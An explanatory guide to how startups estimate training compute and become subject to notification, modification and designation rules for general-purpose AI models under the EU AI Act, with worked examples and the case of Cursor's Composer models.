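Providers may use either method, or another of their choice, as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report figures from both methods and the average of the two. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is more than the Commission's margin, so a startup near the threshold has good reason to try both methods.

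### A worked example

A hypothetical startup plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold. The startup also plans to generate synthetic data and use reinforcement learning.

| Item | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
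| Generating non-public synthetic data | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^23 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

Pre-training and synthetic data together come to exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies only above that figure. Adding reinforcement learning therefore puts the model over the threshold, although it makes up less than 5% of the total. But the order in which the items are added has no legal significance. Without the synthetic data, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the startup could also get below the threshold by using public data instead.

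The rule on discarded data also determines whether this startup crosses the threshold. Suppose it generates its synthetic data with an older 100-billion-parameter model. Running that model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 10^24 FLOP produces 5 trillion tokens. The startup keeps the best 500 billion and includes them in its 15 trillion training tokens. If it had to count only the tokens it kept, generating them would add 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 9.6 × 10^24. Because it must count the discarded tokens as well, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

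The startup can check the pre-training figure against its hardware plan. It expects to run 4,096 H100 chips for 64 days at 40% utilisation:

4,096 × 5,529,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The two methods agree, but the hardware result depends heavily on the utilisation figure. At 45% utilisation over the same 64 days, the chips would perform slightly more than 10^25 operations in pre-training alone. They would also process more tokens than the startup had planned, so a company that sets the length of a run in days rather than tokens can cross the threshold by training more efficiently than it expected.

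The 30% margin describes how accurate an estimate must be. Nothing in the guidelines lets a provider subtract it from the result, so the threshold remains 10^25, not 1.3 × 10^25. With a best estimate of 1.05 × 10^25, the startup should treat its model as over the threshold, even though the true figure could be as low as 7.4 × 10^24. If an estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true figure could be more than 10^25, so a company in that range has to watch its compute closely.

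### Why the estimate comes before the large training run

The European Commission expects providers to make the estimate before they start the large pre-training run. Based on recital 112, it reasons that companies can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they plan training and allocate computing resources in advance. A company that expects to cross it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if the model does not exist yet.

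The early estimate has to include the later training stages that a company already plans. The hypothetical startup plans to use synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so it has to count the compute for both. If it counted only pre-training, it would get 9 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that it had nothing to report.

Erben and colleagues describe when a developer can reliably estimate its training compute. One to three months before training, it knows roughly how large the model and dataset will be, but the compute figure is still uncertain. Two to six weeks before training, it can do small trial runs and base its estimate on measured values. It can be confident in the estimate once it has fixed the design and committed the chips, usually a few days to two weeks before training starts.

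An early figure also helps the startup. The Article 55 duties begin with pre-training, and a small company may need to hire people or improve its security before then. Before training starts, it can also still change the plan cheaply. For example, cutting the dataset from 15 trillion to 14 trillion tokens would reduce the invented startup's total to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. However, a 1% gap leaves almost no room for error, and the Commission could still designate the model.

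If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

### When later training pushes a model over

Suppose the startup replaces its private synthetic data with a public dataset and releases the model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Six months later, it plans another round of reinforcement learning that will take 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This will bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and make the existing model a systemic-risk model.

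Giving the improved version a new name doesn't restart the count, because it is still the same model under the guidelines. The European Commission explains that developers constantly make small changes and sometimes sell a heavily retrained model under a new name, and that it is currently hard to say which changes should create a new model. The Commission's April 2025 draft proposed that further training by the same company would create a distinct model for systemic-risk purposes if it used more than about a third of the threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the final guidelines dropped this rule.

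The startup therefore has to notify the Commission once it knows that the extra training will take the model over the threshold. When the model crosses the threshold, the startup must meet the duties of Article 55, and it loses the open-source exemption if it had one. It could avoid this by making the new round of training smaller or by pre-training a new model from scratch, which would start a new compute count. If it began from the old model's parameters, however, it would have to include the compute used to train them.

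When a company trains an update to a model already on the market and releases it afterwards, the training probably still counts as work done "prior to deployment" under recital 111, because it comes before the deployment of the updated version. The company might object that the original model was already deployed, but the Commission's instruction to monitor compute throughout the model's life is also evidence against that argument.

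### Where the rules are uncertain

The compute used to generate data with another company's model is the hardest item to count. A startup that buys answers through an application programming interface knows how many tokens it received, but often not how many parameters the model used to produce them. Suppose it buys a trillion tokens. Generating them took about 10^23 FLOP if the other model has 50 billion active parameters, or 10^24 if it has 500 billion. The invented startup's total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the first case and 1.05 × 10^25 in the second.

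The hardware method doesn't help here, because the startup has no access to the other company's chips. Ready-made datasets can be even harder to trace. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, whose creators built it with 17 different models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute. UltraFeedback is public, so a startup can leave out the compute used to generate it. For a similar private dataset, it would have to estimate that compute, including what was used for answers that the seller discarded and never mentioned. The Commission accepts approximations when precise information is unavailable and asks providers to explain them, but it is hard to see how a startup could be confident of staying within 30%.

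A startup would be taking a risk if it generated a dataset, put it online and relied on the exemption for public data to stay below the threshold. Read literally, the exemption would let the startup leave out the compute used to generate the data. However, the Commission's reason for the exemption does not fit this case, since the startup knows exactly where the data came from.

It is also unclear how to count failed work. A company must count the compute used to generate rejected samples if it used others from the same batch, but not the compute used in a failed data-generation experiment whose results it discarded entirely. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, for example when a team abandons most of a batch and reuses a small part of it months later. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers, but doesn't mention the compute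 used to run them. Under the general rule, that compute probably counts, because the scores help to improve the model.

Distillation within one company creates a more serious problem. The compute that trained the parent does not count towards the smaller model's total, but the Commission also interprets "model" broadly, to include whatever the same provider develops from a large pre-training run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants of a larger model remain general-purpose AI models if the larger one met the test. By the same logic, a small model that a company distils from its own systemic-risk model could belong to the upper tier however little compute it used itself, though the guidelines do not settle the point. If it does, excluding the parent's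 compute would mainly help startups that distil from another company's model.

### What the AI Office can check

A startup that splits a training run between several cloud companies still counts all of it, by applying the hardware formula to each cloud and adding the results. Splitting the run makes the total harder for anyone else to verify, because each cloud company sees only its own part of the work. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could use this to evade oversight. They also found it unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

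The AI Office can ask the provider for documents and compare the results of the two methods. This would expose a large discrepancy but probably not a small one. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. If the invented startup reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10^25, neither this comparison nor an estimate from benchmark scores would be likely to reveal the underreporting. An employee might report it, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act.

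### Whether a small team can keep the records

For the main training run, the records are manageable. Cloud invoices show how many chips the company rented and for how long, and training software normally logs the number of tokens and the speed. Erben and colleagues list what a provider should be able to produce:

- the chips it used in each phase of training
- the utilisation it measured
- the length of training
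- the number of parameters and how many were active
- its method of estimation and the assumptions behind it

They also note that the largest clusters, with around 100,000 GPUs, have a hardware failure about every half hour, which makes separate logs for each chip unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept cluster-wide averages. The problem is much smaller for a startup with a few thousand chips.

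Some training stages use too little compute to affect the result. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues estimate that training on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while training the original model took 4 × 10^25. They proposed that developers should not have to track minor operations in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total. The Commission did not adopt that exemption, but a team can reasonably use a rough upper estimate for such small items.

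Synthetic data requires more careful record-keeping. A team may generate it over many months with several models, and may delete rejected samples without counting them. It may be impossible to reconstruct those figures later, so the team needs to log the model and token count each time it generates data. This is little work for an engineer, provided the company knows about the rule before it starts.

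Most providers need a compute figure for their technical documentation. Open-source providers below the threshold are exempt from that documentation, but they still need the figure to know whether they qualify for the exemption. The AI Office offers practical guidance on request to companies that have to notify, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

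## When does a startup that adapts someone else's model become responsible for it?

Many businesses in the EU do not develop their own general-purpose models, a Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A startup that puts another company's model into a product without changing it normally has to follow only the Act's rules for AI systems. If it trains the model further, it may become the provider of the modified version. The Act doesn't say how much training that takes, so the Commission set a test in its guidelines.

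### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a startup that modifies a model becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. This threshold is only an indicator, so the European Commission could find a change significant even if it used less compute.

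The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A startup that retrains all of a model's parameters reaches the threshold when it has processed about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 5 trillion, whatever the model's size.

Sometimes a startup cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it either. A fixed figure then applies:

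- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original is a systemic-risk model
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) if it is any other general-purpose model

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these as the general thresholds, but they are only a fallback. They are also stricter than the main rule in nearly every case. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a startup that knows this can use up to 1.3 × 10^25 before it crosses the line, almost four times the fallback. It therefore pays to estimate the original's compute, which is usually possible when the developer has published the parameter count and the number of training tokens.

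A startup that fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface may not count as its modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and an important factor is who controls the model's parameters. If the original developer controls them, the extra training may count as part of the original model's lifecycle.

### What a modifier has to do

A startup that becomes responsible for an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it takes on the lower-tier duties, but only for its own changes. Its documentation need cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need cover only the data it added. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that a provider that keeps training its model must update the summary at least every six months. A startup based outside the EU also needs a representative there.

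These duties may apply to the startup sooner than to the original developer. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes one of those models after August 2025 seems to be bound immediately.

If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The startup must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the one-third threshold, or of learning that it will, and must meet the Article 55 duties.

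The guidelines do not limit those duties to the modification. The Commission applies that limit only to the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. A startup could argue for a broader limit by citing Recital 109, which says in general terms that a modifier's obligations should be limited to its changes. But the Commission's April 2025 draft required a new assessment of systemic risk, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. It would also be hard to assess a modification alone, since any dangerous ability comes from the original and new training together.

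A startup's modified model can also be a systemic-risk model when the original was not, because the original's training compute counts towards the modified model's total. If the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, adding a third of that compute brings the total above 10^25 FLOP. The table applies both tests to invented cases.

| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share of original | Total (FLOP) | Modifier's duties for the model |
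|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 17% | 7 × 10^24 | None |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 40% | 8.4 × 10^24 | Lower tier, for the modification |
| 8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 40% | 1.12 × 10^25 | Both tiers |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 | None |
| 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 20% | 2.4 × 10^25 | None |
| 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 40% | 2.8 × 10^25 | Both tiers |

The fourth case looks like a gap in the rules. The modified model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but the startup added too little to become a provider, and the original developer's count is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Unless the Commission found a significant change on other grounds or designated the model, nobody would have systemic-risk duties for it.

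### Which startups train on this scale

Suppose a startup rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to retrain a systemic-risk model whose original training compute it cannot estimate. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the startup achieves 35% of that. The cluster then performs about 6.9 × 10^17 operations a second and needs roughly 56 days to reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $6.7 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour.

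The fallback for other models is a hundred times lower, and the same cluster would reach it in about 13 hours. Even 64 chips would take only two and a half weeks. A startup that doesn't know how its base model was trained can therefore become a provider on quite a small budget, though only for the modification.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either figure. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a company's own documents takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or ten minutes on the 2,000-chip cluster. Startups that only write prompts for a model or connect it to a database do not train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

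The clearest exception so far is Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had released openly. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. By that figure, Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as the original model's, or nine times the one-third threshold.

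Its successor, Composer 2.5, went further, with 85% of the total compute spent on Cursor's own training, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* attributes the rest equally to Kimi K2.5 and the earlier Kimi K2. If those shares are right, Composer 2.5 took more than 10^25 FLOP in total as long as the two Kimi stages together used more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 25 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would use that much.

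If Cursor supplies these models in the EU, it is probably their provider under the one-third rule. It could still argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, although the Commission treats code as a form of text. It could also argue that it does not control the parameters, because Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 on a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership. That argument is weaker, since a company that has a model developed for it and releases it under its own name is still the provider.

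Cursor is no longer a typical startup. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, and Cursor has told US lawmakers that it will explore phasing out Chinese open models (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor has also announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The one-third rule doesn't matter for such a model, because the company that trains it is the original provider. Other startups that do heavy reinforcement learning on open models are more likely to be in the position Cursor was in with Composer 2.

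### When the original developer has excluded the EU

A startup can also become a provider without doing any training if it sells a product in the EU that contains a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU market. The exclusion must cover both distribution and use of the model there, including as part of a product.

If Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for download in the EU, for example, the provider is Moonshot, not a Paris startup that builds the model into an app. The model has 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot planned to release them under an open licence on 4 November 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

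Suppose Moonshot's licence banned all use in the EU. If the startup sold its app there anyway, it would breach the licence and would also be the model's provider, even if it had not changed a single parameter.

This is a heavier burden than a modifier's because the startup would be responsible for the whole model, with no modification to which its duties could be limited. It would have to describe how Moonshot trained the model and summarise training data it had never seen. Moonshot would not be a provider under the Act and would owe the startup no documentation. The open-source exemption wouldn't help, since it requires a licence that lets anyone use the model.

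If the model had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the startup would also have to meet the systemic-risk duties. A model of this size could easily pass that threshold. A model with 90 billion active parameters, only 3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's total, takes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens.

Paul, Weiss describe the exclusion as a possible safe harbour for developers outside the EU, including those that want to avoid the Act's obligations there, but note that the Commission has not explained how developers must word it. A startup may therefore be unable to tell from a vague licence restriction whether the developer is still the provider. An exclusion added after a model's release in the EU should make no difference, because the model is already on the market.

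### Objections to the one-third rule

A small modification can make a model much more dangerous. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and someone with access to the parameters can undo much of that training with a few million tokens of examples or less. That is far below the one-third threshold, which is 5 trillion tokens for a model originally trained on 15 trillion. Compute is a poor measure of whether a model's safeguards still work, though it is a reasonable measure of how much the model has learned.

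The Commission partly answers this question in its guidelines. Whoever modifies a model can become a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and the compute used is only an indicator of such a change. The Commission also reasons that the original developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that the developer should anticipate smaller ones in its own risk assessment. This works fairly well when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer, but less well for open models, because the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

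Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can give a model new biases and risks, but that the guidelines do not specify who must document a change below the threshold. The law firm thinks responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, which may know nothing about the modification. It advises model developers to write reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines into their contracts. A startup below the threshold could therefore still have a good deal of compliance work under its supplier's contract. Developers of open models have less freedom to impose such terms, because they could lose the open-source exemption by doing so.

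Orrick also suggests that a startup may become the provider by releasing a lightly modified model under its own name. But Paul, Weiss reads the guidelines as letting companies relabel a model with minimal changes without becoming its provider. That reading seems better, because the Commission says that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

The guidelines also don't say whether several small modifications add up. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because the Commission looks at compute over a model's whole life. The rules are even less clear when different companies each make a small modification. If one startup adds 20% to a model's compute and a second adds another 20% to the result, neither has passed the threshold alone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces such problems to the Act's failure to define an AI model clearly, which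 leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated.

The growth of reinforcement learning makes the rule matter more. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold, but eight months later Composer 2 exceeded it about ninefold. This could mean the rule is working as intended, since a company that does most of the training should probably be responsible for the result. But the threshold could also bring in startups that use a lot of compute to make a model better at one narrow task.

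For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower count of compute that covers only parameter updates. It is also unclear whether this count includes a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, some startups could do very large amounts of reinforcement learning without exceeding the threshold. Composer 2.5 would probably exceed it either way, because only about 6% of Cursor's own compute would have to go directly into updates.

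### The Commission's position in 2026

The European Commission has kept the one-third test and both fallback figures, which it repeated in answers to companies' questions that were online in April 2026. It called the test "primarily forward-looking" and said the approach might change as technology and the market evolve. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies, so the Office would probably question a startup near the threshold before opening a formal case.

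None of this resolves the objections about safeguards or repeated modifications. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have revised this part of the guidelines. Its review of the 10^25 FLOP threshold could still change the fallback for systemic-risk models, which is a third of that threshold. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback would rise to 3.3 × 10^25, and the startup with 2,000 chips would need about a year and a half to reach it.

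## How do notification and designation work?

A startup that expects its model to exceed 10^25 FLOP has to tell the Commission, usually before training finishes. The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier by its own decision, known as designation, even if the model used far less compute. Article 52 of the Act governs both procedures and makes no allowance for company size.

### When a startup has to notify

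The European Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires the provider to notify "without delay" and within two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will. The Commission recognises only two triggers for now: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying someone else's systemic-risk model with more than a third of its original compute. A delegated act could add others.

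The provider doesn't need a licence from the AI Office and can train and release the model without waiting for a reply to its notification. The model enters the upper tier as soon as it meets the condition, whether or not the provider has notified the AI Office.

When a company "knows" that its model will cross the threshold is harder to determine. Under the guidelines, a provider may have to submit a notification once it can reasonably foresee that this is reasonably likely, which is well short of certainty. The estimate that providers should make before pre-training will normally settle the question.

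The hypothetical startup's training plan comes to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If the startup adopts the plan on 1 March, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March. If its 64-day pre-training run starts on 1 April, the Commission will know about the model around eleven weeks before pre-training ends.

A small company's plans often depend on money it hasn't raised yet. The guidelines don't discuss this, but they link the provider's knowledge to planning and to the "upfront allocation of compute resources". A startup that has reserved the chips clearly knows enough to have to notify, but one that has only described a large training run to investors probably doesn't. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification, so a startup that later cancels or shrinks the run would presumably tell the AI Office.

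A startup that intends to release its model in the EU may well have to notify while the model is still in development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models at that stage, but Article 52 expressly covers cases where a model has yet to meet the condition for notification. A company that trains a model purely for research and has no plans to release it has a better case for not notifying, because the duty falls only on providers.

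### What the notification contains and how to send it

The notification itself can be short. The guidelines ask for two things in particular:

- the estimated compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations

A company that trained a model from scratch reports its total training compute, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company modified a systemic-risk model, whether it must notify depends on the compute used for the modification. A company that added 8 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that originally took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

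Rounding can bring an estimate that is just above the threshold down to the threshold itself. For example, 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. A startup in this position should give the unrounded figure in its description of the method, so that the AI Office can see why the startup notified it.

The guidelines don't require a risk assessment or the model's parameters at this stage. A provider can contest the classification by sending its arguments with the notification, but these need evidence about the model's capabilities and take much more work.

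Providers must submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A representative in the EU can submit it for a foreign company. Providers also use EU SEND to report incidents and to request that a designation be reassessed.

The European Commission calls notification one of the "straightforward" duties and expects providers to fulfil it "without any further delay". It has been more lenient about complex duties such as risk assessment, and accepts that some providers may not manage everything at once. A startup can therefore hope for some patience while it develops its safety testing, but it shouldn't expect the same if it fails to notify the Commission.

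### What happens if the provider stays silent

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that it was not notified about, it can designate the model on its own initiative. The provider may also face a fine for failing to notify.

Under the guidelines, the Article 55 duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the Commission's designation decision. If a startup's model crosses the threshold in June and the Commission finds out the following February, the startup has already owed those duties for eight months. If it did nothing about them, it was in breach for the whole period.

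The risk of discovery depends on what the Commission can find out for itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute.

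### Designation of models below the threshold

A provider whose model used less than 10^25 FLOP has nothing to notify and no Article 55 duties unless the Commission designates the model. The EU AI Act allows this if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. The consequences differ from those of crossing the threshold:

| How the model enters the upper tier | When the extra duties start | How the provider can contest it |
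|---|---|---|
| It exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the provider notifies | When it meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notification |
| It exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider does not notify and the Commission designates it | When it met the condition | Unclear, as the reassessment procedure does not cover this case |
| The Commission designates it under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |

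A designation under Annex XIII is not retroactive, but it could still take effect abruptly. A company can predict that its model will cross the compute threshold and prepare before pre-training. A designated startup, however, may have released its model months earlier without any of the testing or security that Article 55 requires, and neither the Act nor the guidelines give it a transition period. A startup that relied on the open-source exemption also loses that exemption.

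The startup should at least get some warning. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to hear a provider before rejecting its arguments against classification. It bases this on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. A designation is such a measure, so the Commission would have to hear the startup first.

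### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk.

Article 90 of the Act lets the panel alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can respond by designating the model under Annex XIII. The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model already meets the conditions for the upper tier, which could help the Commission find providers that should have notified it.

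An alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and the provider's point of contact. It doesn't oblige the Commission to designate a model. Before deciding, the Commission may use its investigative powers once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the national governments.

For a startup, the panel mainly increases the number of people who might notice its model. The AI Office's staff are likely to concentrate on the largest laboratories, but a researcher on the panel may come across a small company's unusually capable model during ordinary work.

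### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII tells the Commission to take seven criteria into account:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens
- (c) the training compute, or other indications of it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type
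- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
- (f) whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach
- (g) the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight its criteria, and only the one on market reach has a numerical threshold. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a model does not have to score highly on every criterion. The Commission can update the criteria through delegated acts.

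The criteria on parameters, data and compute mostly make designation less likely for startups, because their models tend to be small. The criterion on inputs and outputs mentions biological sequences, which would matter for a broad language model that can also work with genetic data. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that can only analyse proteins is probably too narrow to qualify.

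Criterion (e) is the most likely to catch a small model. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. Developers can improve both considerably without much additional pre-training, and so with little increase in training compute.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach when the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A small company could quite easily have that many business users. If each paid €20 a month, the provider would earn €2.4 million a year, less than a twentieth of the turnover limit for an SME.

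The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, uses the same number. But under that law a platform must also have at least 45 million monthly end users in the EU, and its owner must have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. The AI Act has no test of company size.

A model that passes 10,000 business users meets one of the seven criteria for designation as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must still assess the model overall and decide whether to designate it. The provider does not have to notify the Commission that it has reached that number.

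The Act also doesn't define a "registered business user". A company that sells access through its own accounts can count its customers, but people can usually download an open model without registering with the developer. It is unclear whether a startup must also count the customers of another company that has built the model into its software. If only direct customers count, a widely copied open model could have enormous reach but no registered business users.

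### Could reach alone be enough?

The wording of Article 51 suggests that a model could be designated for its reach alone. The article refers to capabilities "or" an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII treats reach as evidence of impact. Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, also says that thresholds could take into account how a provider will market a model and how many users it may affect.

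But a systemic risk must, by definition, be specific to high-impact capabilities. On that definition, a mediocre model does not pose a systemic risk just because many businesses use it. Its provider would have a good argument against a designation based only on customer numbers. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied mainly on capabilities and used reach as supporting evidence, and it would probably prefer to do so.

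### How a small model could be designated

Suppose a startup with 40 employees trains a model with 33 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, so the startup does not have to notify the Commission. It publishes the parameters under an open licence.

The startup then uses reinforcement learning to turn the model into an agent that finds and fixes security flaws in software. This adds 3 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 2.3 × 10^24. The new version can work for hours without supervision, using a web browser and a command line. In independent tests, it finds and exploits flaws about as well as the leading models. The startup also sells access to a hosted version, and 12,000 European businesses sign up.

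The model's size, data and compute count against designation, but its test results, autonomy and tools count in favour, and its 12,000 business users mean it is presumed to have a high market impact. The scientific panel could alert the Commission that the model poses a concrete risk of large-scale cyberattacks, and the Commission could then designate it. The startup would have the same duties as OpenAI from the day the Commission informed it of the decision.

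The main legal question would be whether the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It matches them at cybersecurity but may be far behind in science, languages and general knowledge. The startup would argue that the comparison should cover all capabilities. The Commission could answer that the upper tier exists because of dangerous capabilities, and that one can be enough to cause serious harm. The Act does not settle this, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

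The startup would be much less likely to be designated if its model had only one of these features. A model with 12,000 business customers but ordinary abilities would raise the doubts about reach described above. An autonomous agent that performs well below the leading models would also be a poor candidate for designation, since autonomy matters mainly for what the model can do with it.

### How likely a designation looks

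As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model, and most startups' chance of designation looks small. The threshold already captures more models than the AI Office can easily supervise, and the Commission has to build the case for a designation itself. Studies from the Joint Research Centre give it some methods, but applying them to a small company's model takes time that the AI Office could spend on the leading laboratories. The AI Office sent its questions about safety incidents in autumn 2026 to OpenAI and Anthropic.

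Designation could become more common as small models improve, particularly through distillation and reinforcement learning, and more of them gain capabilities once limited to the largest models. It could also become more common if the compute threshold rises, because designation would then be the main way to bring dangerous models trained with less compute into the upper tier. A higher threshold would therefore not guarantee that a startup's model stays outside that tier.

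### Asking for a reassessment

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII, but no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but is not obliged to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

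For example, a startup that the Commission designates on 1 February 2027 can make its first request on 1 August. If the Commission takes three months to uphold the designation, the startup can ask again on 1 May 2028. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. A designated startup should expect to comply for at least six months and probably longer.

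A startup can meet the requirement for new reasons even if its model has not changed, because the standard for comparison rises as the most advanced models improve. The model may fall out of the leading group within a year, and benchmark results showing the gap would be objective and new. A large fall in the number of business users could also help if the designation relied on reach.

This procedure is less useful to a startup that thinks the Commission was wrong from the beginning, because an error in the original decision is not a reason that has arisen since. The startup would instead have to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. If it waited six months to request a reassessment, it would miss that deadline. A court case also does not suspend the designation unless the judges order it.

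### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while respecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The article doesn't set a date for the first version or specify what information the list must include about each model.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published its list of models with systemic risk. Its pages on Article 52, the guidelines and the summary of provider obligations contain no such list, count of notifications or designated models. The list may be published elsewhere, and these pages don't show how many notifications the AI Office has received privately.

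In answers to questions about its enforcement powers, the European Commission says that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025, and that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code. The Commission must therefore have some idea of who those providers are, but it does not name them in its answers.

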